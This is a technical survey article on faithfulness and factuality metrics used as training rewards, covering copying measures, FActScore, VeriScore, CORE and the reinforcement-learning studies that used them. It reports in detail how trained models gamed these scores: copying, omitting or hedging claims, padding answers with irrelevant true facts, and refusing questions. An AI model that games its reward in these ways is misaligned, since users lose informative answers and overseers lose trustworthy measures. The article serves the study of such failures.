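Summaries built by repeatedly adding the article sentence that most raised the QuestEval score beat every system in two datasets on QuestEval. In one of those datasets, they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. QuestEval also scored nearly every system above the human-written references. Neither result is conclusive, since ROUGE is a weak guide to quality and the CNN/DailyMail references are also flawed.

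In German, "Kater" means both a tomcat and a hangover. Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, gave the mistranslation "he has only one powerful cat" a higher score (−0.4) than the correct translation about a hangover (−1.6). It can't score the better translation higher if its own model would make the same mistake.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such scorers to diagnose problems instead of maximizing their scores. They accept that faithfulness has to be checked against the source, with or without a reference.

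### Why can a good metric be a bad reward?

Researchers usually test a metric on outputs from existing systems, so a rare kind of output has little effect on the result, even if the metric scores it very inaccurately. But training a model on the metric makes outputs that score well more common.

Suppose one output in 1,000 contains an empty phrase and scores 0.98, while all the others score 0.60. This would barely change the metric's correlation with human ratings on a typical test set. Under a KL penalty, however, the ideal policy reweights outputs by exp(r/β), the general form of the rule for the entailment reward. With β = 0.05, the padded outputs gain on the rest by a factor of

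exp((0.98 − 0.60) ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2,000

They started at odds of about 1 to 1,000, so they end at about 2 to 1 and make up two thirds of the policy's outputs.

A scorer's fault can also be harmless when comparing systems but harmful in training. When two systems in Godbole and Jia's data clearly differed in how often they made unsupported claims, none of the five scorers ranked the worse system significantly above the better one. The scorers are biased towards copied wording, but this matters little if both systems copy about equally. In training, a policy can exploit the bias by copying more to raise its reward.

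Gharsallah and colleagues likewise note that a scorer can track real errors closely and still change its score in response to additions that leave the facts unchanged. Tests of a scorer as a reward therefore need to include text that a policy might learn to write. Pang and colleagues suggest repeatedly having people rate the policy's latest outputs and retraining the scorer on those ratings. This can correct exploits as they appear, but it requires much of the human effort that automatic scores were supposed to save.

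## When is a gain in faithfulness only more copying?

A gain in faithfulness is only more copying when the trained model is no more faithful than a similar model that copies just as much. Copying raises faithfulness because a source nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced the question-answering scorer of that name, noted that extractive summarizers are largely faithful for this reason, and that errors become more common as models reword more. In answers checked by hand, Pham and colleagues found that the source passages did not support 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

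Let ρ be the share of an output's sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the source supports, and s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. The overall share of supported sentences is

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

With the figures above, s_a is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981. If a model increases the share of sentences it copies from 20% to 80%, R rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Unsupported sentences fall from 10% of the output to 4%, even though the sentences the model writes itself are unsupported just as often as before.

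### How to measure copying

*Newsroom* introduced the two usual measures, coverage and density. A program reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the article, marks that run as a copied fragment, and continues after it. If the summary has |S| words and each fragment f has |f| words,

coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

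Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a copied fragment. Density is the average length of the copied fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

An article might read "A storm closed the old bridge in Marlow on Monday. Engineers found two cracked beams. Repairs will take six weeks." One possible summary is "The old bridge in Marlow is shut and repairs will take six weeks". This summary has 13 words and copies two five-word fragments from the article, so its coverage is 10/13 = 0.77 and its density is (25 + 25)/13 = 3.8.

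Another is "Engineers cracked two beams on Monday". Every word comes from the article, so coverage is 1. The only fragment longer than one word is "on Monday", so density is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/6 = 1.3. The sentence is false, so high coverage alone doesn't make a summary faithful. A model can rearrange the source's words into a new claim, but there are fewer ways to do this when the copied fragments are long.

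### Human feedback can also reward copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Labelers chose the best of four summaries, and the reward model learned from their choices. Training with 60,000 labels per dataset produced what the paper calls "smart copiers". The researchers checked the accuracy of 30 summaries from each model on each dataset.

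| Training | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | – | – | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised | – | – | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |

Human feedback greatly improved accuracy only where it also led to wholesale copying. The model that started from supervised training copied much less, and feedback hardly improved its accuracy.

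Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The model copied selectively, starting 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The pretrained model also skipped such openings, so the reward may have taught it little beyond copying more.

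Ziegler and colleagues trace the copying to how people labeled the summaries. The team told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The pretrained model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. Some labelers also used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since it is much easier to find a sentence in an article than to verify a paraphrase. The team collected labels continuously during training, which made quality control harder, and didn't catch the problem in time. On Reddit posts, two authors picked the same summary 61% of the time, but an author and a labeler agreed less than half the time.

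So a reward learned from people can have the same fault as an entailment scorer. The labelers correctly judged copied summaries to be more accurate, but rewarding those summaries taught the model to copy, which is the easiest way to be accurate.

In their later project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, trained the labelers closely and gave them regular feedback. They measured copying as the longest common subsequence of word pairs between summary and post, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. The policy with 6.7 billion parameters copied slightly less than its supervised baseline (46.0% against 48.9%), but the one with 1.3 billion parameters copied more than its own (53.3% against 49.0%).

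Better labeling probably helped reduce copying, but it can't be the only cause. These policies started from supervised models, and that alone had kept copying low in the earlier project. Labelers comparing two summaries from the same supervised model also still chose the one with more copied text 56% to 58% of the time.

### Comparing models that copy equally

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a direct test. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a headline dataset, by the coverage of the reference, split them into four equal groups, and trained a separate BART model on each, with nothing added to improve faithfulness. Three crowd workers then judged whether each model's summaries of 200 articles were faithful.

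The model trained on the least copied references had a coverage of 50.3%, and workers judged its summaries faithful 71.8% of the time. The other three models had coverage of 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%, and faithfulness of 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%, respectively. These four points form a trade-off curve, which shows the faithfulness a developer could get just by choosing training examples with more or less copying. A system's effective faithfulness is how far its faithfulness lies above or below the curve at the same coverage.

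The test included two published methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples whose references the model predicts very poorly, since these often contain unsupported details. The other method uses the DAE scorer to find unsupported words in the references and leaves them out of the training loss. Neither method uses reinforcement learning, but the same test would work for a policy trained with it.

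Ladhak and colleagues also built a selector that takes one summary from each of the four models, scores them with a faithfulness classifier trained on the workers' judgments, and picks the least copied summary whose score passes a threshold. The last two columns of the table are linearly interpolated between the four points of the curve.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
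|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training with DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Selector, stricter threshold | 79.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 | +0.1 |

Both published methods, training with DAE and Loss Truncation, beat ordinary BART but not the curve. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, training with DAE beat the curve, but Loss Truncation again fell below it. The selector beat the curve on both datasets.

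The Gigaword figures don't quite support Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that most of the published gains came from copying. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which corresponds to a gain of only 0.6 points in faithfulness along the curve, but its faithfulness rose by 3.8. Ordinary BART was below the curve, and most of Loss Truncation's gain came from closing that gap. A fairer conclusion is that Loss Truncation did no better than training on a well-chosen quarter of the data. With 200 articles, each faithfulness figure also has a margin of error of at least 3 points, so the selector's lead on Gigaword could be due to chance.

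The most encouraging result came from replacing the classifier with human judgments. Picking the least copied of the summaries that workers judged faithful gave 98.0% faithfulness at a coverage of only 63.6%. The faithfulness figure is somewhat too optimistic, since any summary the workers wrongly passed also counts as a success. Still, at least one of the four models usually wrote a summary that was both faithful and reworded, and the hard part was identifying it.

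### Changing how much one model copies

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying without retraining. As the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for each copied fragment:

λ(f) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

With h = 4, copying a four-word fragment halves the probability, and copying an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Copying two separate four-word fragments divides it only by 4, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. Replacing λ with 1/λ rewards copying instead.

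They then collected crowd workers' judgments of 10,200 summaries. For each summary, three workers saw one sentence highlighted, along with the nine article sentences most similar to it, and judged whether the article supported the highlighted sentence. Only about 15% of applicants passed the qualifying test, and hidden questions with known answers later caught careless workers. Across seven sets of 150 summaries, the share that workers judged factual correlated at 0.88 with the share judged factual by professional editors who had read everything in full.

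The abstractiveness score in the table is 100% minus an average of several measures of overlap with the article, so a higher score means less copying.

| Training data | Setting | Abstractiveness | Judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | copying rewarded | 9.7% | 94.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | no adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail | mild penalty | 43.5% | 87.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | strong penalty | 70.8% | 76.7% |
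| XSum | copying strongly rewarded | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| XSum | no adjustment | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| XSum | strong penalty | 88.3% | 40.7% |

The CNN/DailyMail and XSum models both made more errors when they copied less, but copying explains only part of the difference in their factuality. On their trend lines, at 50% abstractiveness, the CNN/DailyMail model would be factual 84.4% of the time and the XSum model 56.7%. The XSum model has learned from its references to invent details, and it still does so when it copies more.

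The same method helps to explain an older result. Falke and colleagues attributed the many errors of Chen and Bansal's ROUGE-trained system to rewriting. Dreyer and colleagues found that BART rewrites almost as much (16.8% abstractiveness against 18.9%), yet workers judged its output factual 91.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for Chen and Bansal's system. Rewriting therefore needn't cause that many errors, but the ROUGE reward isn't necessarily to blame, because BART is a stronger model in general.

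Dreyer and colleagues also propose a combined score, (2 × factuality + abstractiveness)/3. It gives the strongly penalized CNN/DailyMail model 74.7 and the unadjusted one 66.7. The strongly penalized model therefore ranks best, even though nearly a quarter of its judged sentences contain errors. Few readers would accept that many errors in return for fresher wording, so it is safer to report factuality and abstractiveness separately.

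### Did the entailment reward only teach copying?

Probably not. In Roit and colleagues' most faithful model, density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 and coverage from 68.9% to 75.0%, while the share of ratings that found the summary fully supported doubled to 57%. A policy that copied whole sentences would have had a density in the teens. (They identified fragments with a different routine from *Newsroom*'s, so their densities aren't comparable with those in other papers.)

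Coverage rose even though the model didn't copy more words. Multiplying coverage by average length gives about 15 words from the article per summary before training and 13 after. Words from outside the article fell from about 6.7 to 4.4. The model mostly dropped words, and it dropped a larger share of the words from outside the article than of those from it.

Two comparisons suggest that an ordinary model at 75% coverage would be much less faithful than Roit and colleagues' model, though they didn't build a trade-off curve to measure this directly. They tested CLIFF, a summarizer trained to prefer references to versions with planted errors. CLIFF had a coverage of 73.4% and a higher density, 1.21, but raters judged its summaries fully supported only 28.3% of the time. It is a much smaller model, which may account for some of the gap. And when Dreyer and colleagues made their XSum model copy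 far more, its factuality rose by 8 points, compared with Roit and colleagues' gain of 29.

Low density doesn't show that the remaining rewording was sound, though. The false sentence about engineers cracking beams also has a low density.

### Penalizing copying directly

Models trained on claim checkers have copied much more than this. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B nearly doubled its copying when trained without a KL penalty. Subtracting a penalty for copying from the reward reduced the share of copied words to 11.8%, from 38.8% before training, but the model then refused 64.5% of questions, up from 6.1%. Of the sentences it did write, 67.4% added nothing beyond what the question implied, up from 21.5%.

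The problem also occurs without GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. With the better-supported answer marked as preferred, DPO raised copying to 53.4%. Copying still rose to 44.9% when both answers in each pair copied about equally.

Pham and colleagues judge a model only on sentences it wrote itself rather than copied, which removes copying from the comparison without a trade-off curve. They report both the error rate of those sentences and the number of supported sentences per answer, because a model could lower its error rate by writing less. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, their method of giving credit to individual sentences cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. Other models did the judging for both figures.

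### Is copying a fault?

Some readers want copied text. A doctor checking a dose or a lawyer checking a clause may need the exact words, and a quotation is easy to verify. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, make this case for medicine and train models to copy. They prompt a model to write answers that contain a lot of copied text, then use DPO to train it to prefer those answers.

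Long and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, trained on only 365 examples, scored 92.8% on a test in which the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model has to answer from the passage. The best competing method, trained on 18,000 examples, scored 80.2%. But Long and colleagues also added the correct answer to the preferred examples and wrong answers to some of the rejected ones, so copying may not explain the whole improvement.

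Copying can also increase without making summaries much less readable. *BLooP* (2026) makes a language model favor word pairs from the source as it writes, without any extra training. Human evaluators judged the summaries more faithful and no less readable. However, the summaries contained 2.0% of the words that were in the human-written references but not in the source, down from 4.0%.

Copying is least suitable when a summary has to be very short or combine facts from different parts of a document, since no single sentence may contain them all. Readers also often prefer reworded text. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), the most reworded answers were rated more than three times as useful as answers made of source extracts. But the share of their text supported by citations was less than half as large, and people took longer to check them. Cutting irrelevant parts from the extracts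 made them considerably more useful, so readers disliked them partly because of the irrelevant text.

Copied sentences can also mislead when they lose their context. Suppose an article reads, "The minister met the bank's chairman. The chairman faces fraud charges. He resigned on Friday." A summary that copies the first and last sentences seems to report that the minister resigned. Its coverage is 1, and a checker that looks at one sentence at a time would find no error.

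## How can a model score as more factual by saying less?

A model can score as more factual by saying less because the usual score is factual precision, the share of an output's claims that the evidence supports. Leaving out a doubtful claim raises this share, even if the claim was probably true and the reader needed it. Some models trained on precision have instead learned to write more, padding their answers with safe statements that don't address the question.

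Suppose an answer makes n claims, and pᵢ is the probability that claim i is true. The expected precision is the average

m = (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

If the model drops a claim with probability p, the average changes by

(m − p) ÷ (n − 1)

This is positive whenever p is below m. The model can therefore keep raising its expected precision by dropping its weakest claim until only the safest one is left. With five claims at 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, it goes like this:

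| Claims kept | Expected precision | Expected number of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.81 | 4.04 |
| Best four | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| Best three | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Best two | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Best one | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An answer with two claims, both correct, has a precision of 1. A longer answer with eight correct claims out of ten has a precision of 0.8, even though it contains four times as many correct claims.

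Dropping a claim is sometimes the right decision. If a true claim helps the reader by b and a false one harms them by c, a claim is worth making when its probability of being true, p, is above c ÷ (b + c). If b and c are equal, the cutoff is 0.5, however many other claims the answer contains. When the score is precision, the cutoff is the average probability that the other claims are true, so it rises each time the model drops its least likely claim. That is why the model in the table eventually drops a claim that is 95% likely to be true.

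Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer responses had lower precision, mainly because models run out of facts they know reliably, rather than because early errors lead to later ones or because the context is longer. But to raise its precision by saying less, a model has to drop doubtful claims in particular. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer the shortest of its sampled answers made very few claims and still had poor precision.

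Suppose a user asks about a surgeon. The model is sure that she was born in Bergen, but less sure that she was born in 1931 and won a certain prize in 1974. It could raise its precision in four ways:

- Omission: it leaves out the prize, although it is probably right about it.
- Brevity: it stops after the birthplace, or declines to answer at all.
- Hedging: it writes "born in the 1930s" or "she may have won a prize".
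- Irrelevance: it adds that Bergen is in Norway and that surgeons perform operations.

Irrelevance makes the answer longer, so a penalty for short answers does nothing to prevent it.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known score of this kind. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each give one piece of information. The scorer then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The score of an answer is

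f(y) = number of facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ number of facts

A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. When people checked biographies by hand, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT had declined 14.2% of the requests, and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would be about half as large.

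Min and colleagues warned that a model could score higher by abstaining or giving fewer facts, and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts beside the score. The PyPI page for their *FActScore* software lists nearly equal scores for two open models, 47.7 for Alpaca 13B and 46.6 for Vicuna 13B, but Alpaca gives 17 facts per biography and Vicuna gives 51. A typical Vicuna biography therefore has roughly 24 supported facts and 27 unsupported ones, against 8 and 9 for Alpaca. Readers could reasonably disagree about which is better.

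A precise answer can also miss something essential. One biography of Mary I of England tells how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

Two later scorers changed how claims are chosen and checked. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that this relevance check sometimes removed claims worth checking. SAFE also split texts too finely, which gave easy facts extra weight through overlapping claims. From one description of a museum, it extracted four such claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place."

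VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. It searches Google for each claim and counts it as supported only if the results support every part of it. Three raters preferred the claims VeriScore extracted to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted only 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims the same as contradicted ones, so a true but poorly documented detail lowers a model's score as much as an invented one. Training on VeriScore therefore rewards a policy for sticking to well-known facts.

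### Penalties for short answers

The released FActScore software adds a length penalty that isn't in the paper's definition. According to PyPI, it applies to answers with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences. The code, which uithub reproduces, multiplies the score of an answer with n facts by

exp(1 − 10/n)

when n is 10 or less. Two correct claims out of two now score 0.02, far below the 0.80 for eight out of ten. Above 10 facts, however, the penalty disappears. Ten correct claims out of ten score 1, while 45 out of 50 score 0.9.

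SAFE's repair, which VeriScore also uses, adds a measure of recall. If S is the number of supported claims, C the total number of claims and K the number a good answer should contain,

P = S/C

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A response with no supported claims scores zero. With K = 10, a response with two claims, both supported, scores 0.33, and one with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.80.

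As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (C + K), which has the same form as the F1 in ROUGE, so the same break-even rule applies. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true is more than half the current F1@K. At an F1@K of 0.80, even a claim that is only 41% likely to be true is worth adding, so a model can raise its expected score with some guessing. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise any further and only precision counts, so a model can again score higher by saying less.

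The choice of K therefore matters but is rather arbitrary. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models make in each subject area, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual, reports precision alongside F1.

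### Trivial and repeated claims

Counting supported claims also doesn't show whether they are informative. A biography of Joe Biden that said ten times that he is human would have perfect precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to exploit this. They wrote a few sample texts, some full of trivial claims and others that repeated easy facts in new words, and had a language model produce many more in each style. They then used these texts for supervised training of Mistral-7B and GPT-2.

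| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Mistral, yet its trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

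CORE is a filter that selects claims before the scorer checks them. It starts from a list of generic statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "the person exists", and gives each claim the weight

w = −log P(claim | generic statements)

A claim that follows from the generic statements has a weight near zero, and the filter drops it. CORE then picks the set of remaining claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another, so a repeated fact counts only once.

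In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then appended trivial or repeated sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals, but they never did so with CORE.

CORE is still a precision score. A text with only one informative, true claim scores 100%, so the filter doesn't discourage omission or brevity. CORE also relies on entailment classifiers, and a policy could learn to exploit their errors. The experiments used CORE only to evaluate text, not as a reward.

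### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward for GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions, starting with supervised training on the most precise of ten sampled responses to each question. The reward was

r = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, so the team rewrote it to check claims in parallel, which reduced the time to less than five seconds.

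The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
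| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Surprisingly, the number of supported claims rose even with precision as the only reward. It fell from 23.5 to 17.5 in the supervised stage, then rose to 30.0 during reinforcement learning.

The "+ 1" in the precision term, which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero, is part of the explanation because it favors longer answers. If all its claims are true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 = 0.50, while an answer with fifty scores 50/51 = 0.98. An answer with eight true claims out of ten (8/11 = 0.73) therefore scores higher than one with two out of two (2/3 = 0.67).

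At the lengths in the table, though, this effect is small. If precision stays at 70%, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the term by less than 0.01. The more important reason is probably that adding an above-average claim raises precision, just as dropping a below-average one does. When a model is right only 45% of the time, almost any safe statement is above average, whether or not it answers the question. One certain claim and fifty certain claims both have perfect precision, but the "+ 1" gives the fifty a higher score.

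So the model instead exploited the score by giving correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the detail term lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose again. When Chen and colleagues looked at the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less pertinent. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with the precision reward alone. But giving detail ten times the weight pushed the win rate below 50% again.

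A win rate below 50% doesn't prove that the answers were worse overall. The original model's answers contained twice as many unsupported claims as those from the model trained with the precision reward. No people rated the answers, and a judge that doesn't look anything up could easily miss that difference.

Training on preference pairs had similar problems. A model trained with DPO to prefer the more precise answer in each pair reached a precision of 67.8 but a win rate of only 37.8. Chen and colleagues had already restricted the training to pairs of answers with similar lengths. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so without this restriction DPO would have taught the model to be brief.

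### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Another approach is to list the facts that an answer should contain. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, the list comes from the model itself. Before training, it answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps the important supported ones as a checklist of about 11 facts. During training, an answer earns

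recall = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ all checklist facts

A second term is the share of mentioned checklist facts that the answer gets right. A third term, the truthfulness reward, covers claims beyond the checklist. A classifier trained on the checked claims scores each claim in the answer, and the reward is the average of those scores. Dropping a claim that scores below the average therefore raises the reward.

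These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and recall is capped at 32 supported claims. The win rate is against the untrained model on LongFact, another set of questions.

| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
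| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward by itself produced the predicted exploit, raising precision by 29 points and lowering recall by the same amount. But on LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.3%, and the judge still preferred the untrained model's answers. The LongFact result is closer to what happened with Chen and colleagues' precision reward.

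The win rates also call for some caution. The checklist reward won 95% of comparisons even though precision on LongFact fell slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. The judge, GPT-4.1, was supposed to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness, but it seems to have given comprehensiveness much more weight. The untrained model was also easy to beat because it had no instruction training.

A simpler reward, which combined FActScore with the number of claims, did nearly as well as the checklist method in some tests. Li and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned to reason from another model's outputs. Rewarding FActScore alone raised its LongWiki precision from 53.2% to 64.7% but lowered recall from 50.3% to 47.2%. With the combined reward, recall rose to 61.6% and precision was 56.8%. On LongFact, the combined reward produced an F1@64 of 0.685, compared with 0.692 for the checklist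 method.

The checklist's clearer advantage is speed. It took about 20 hours to prepare, but computing rewards with it then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The checklist should also discourage answers like the one about Leon Wildes, since facts about immigration law would not match a list of facts about him. But it contains only facts that the model could already state, so it can't teach the model new ones.

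### When should a model decline to answer?

For questions with one short answer, a reward can give explicit credit for declining. TruthRL, as Li and colleagues describe it, distinguishes correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions. Suppose these earn 1, −1 and 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer when p is above 0.5. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c and abstaining earns a, the cutoff is

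p > (a + c) ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 3 and a = 0, for example, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the cutoff is zero, so the model should always guess. FActScore creates the opposite incentive. It leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining any question on which it expects to score below its average.

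A model may know some parts of a long answer and not others. A binary reward could give 1 if retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, the average reward is 0.95 for an answer with one claim but about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) for an answer with ten. Precision, the share of claims that pass, would average 0.95 for both, so the binary reward favors short answers more strongly.

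A KL penalty limits this push toward fewer claims. As with the entailment reward, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among answers that score the same. If that model wrote one-claim and ten-claim answers equally often, and the policy then produced only passing ones, 61% would have one claim, a moderate increase from 50%.

The larger weakness of a reward that penalized only contradictions is that it would not penalize claims the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Most of the unsupported claims in Song and colleagues' sample were of this kind. Almost any vague statement would also go unpenalized.

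### Honest hedging and evasion

Roit and colleagues trained a summarizer with an entailment reward, and it began to make some details vaguer. Rewarding precision encourages the same behavior, because a model that writes "born in the 1930s" instead of "born in 1931" does not lower its precision and may raise it.

Qualified claims such as "she may have won the prize" affect the score less predictably, depending on how the scorer extracts them. It might ignore the statement as unverifiable, check it as if "may" weren't there, or accept it because almost anything may be true. Scorers can also penalize honesty. In Min and colleagues' data, one answer stated that little information was available about a Romanian writer, Zamfir Arbore. The annotators labeled this an unsupported fact, though refusing the whole request would not have lowered the model's score.

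Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how much vaguer or more tentative their models became, but both give examples. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, Chen and colleagues' original model gave a false founder, a false founding date and an invented number of emergency visits. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits. It gave 1736 as the founding year and wrote that the hospital had "undergone significant transformations", which would be true of almost any hospital that old.

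The example from Li and colleagues is similarly mixed. In a profile of the lawyer Amal Clooney, their trained model corrected her Oxford college and American law school, but it also added that she often speaks at international forums and conferences, which would fit many prominent lawyers.

CORE's weights could help measure this. If the average weight of a model's claims fell during training while its precision rose, the model would probably be replacing specific claims with generic ones.

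Leaving out the invented founder was a legitimate improvement, because the model couldn't reliably name the real one. Vagueness is an exploit when the model can supply the correct detail but omits it because omission protects the score. One test is to ask the model for the missing detail directly, several times. If it keeps giving the right answer, it could have included the detail.

The test for qualified claims is calibration. For example, about 70% of the claims that a model calls 70% likely should be true. A model that attaches "possibly" to everything fails this test because readers can't tell its certain claims from its guesses.

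A reward can encourage calibration if the model states a probability q for each claim. The Brier score gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, and 0.25 if it states either 50% or 90%. Stating the real probability always minimizes the average penalty, so needless hedging lowers the reward. But a model can still reduce its average penalty by making only claims it is certain about, so this reward would also need a term for detail or recall.

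## What happened when dialogue models were trained on automatic rewards?

Dialogue models trained on automatic rewards often scored higher by adopting habits that make conversation poor, such as asking a question every turn, reciting facts about themselves, or giving everyone the same reply. Adding terms to the reward, or a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, prevented the worst of these habits, and people then found some real improvements. But there is less evidence for dialogue than for summarization, and few experiments had people talk with the trained model.

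### Why is a reference reply a poor guide?

Two good replies to a message may have nothing in common, unlike two good summaries of an article, which usually share its main names and events. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a film. One sensible reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active". Another is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" If the first is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0.

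Liu and colleagues collected five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. One reply was picked at random, three came from dialogue systems and a person wrote the fifth. Volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlation between scores and ratings.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
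| BLEU-2 (up to word pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of average word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
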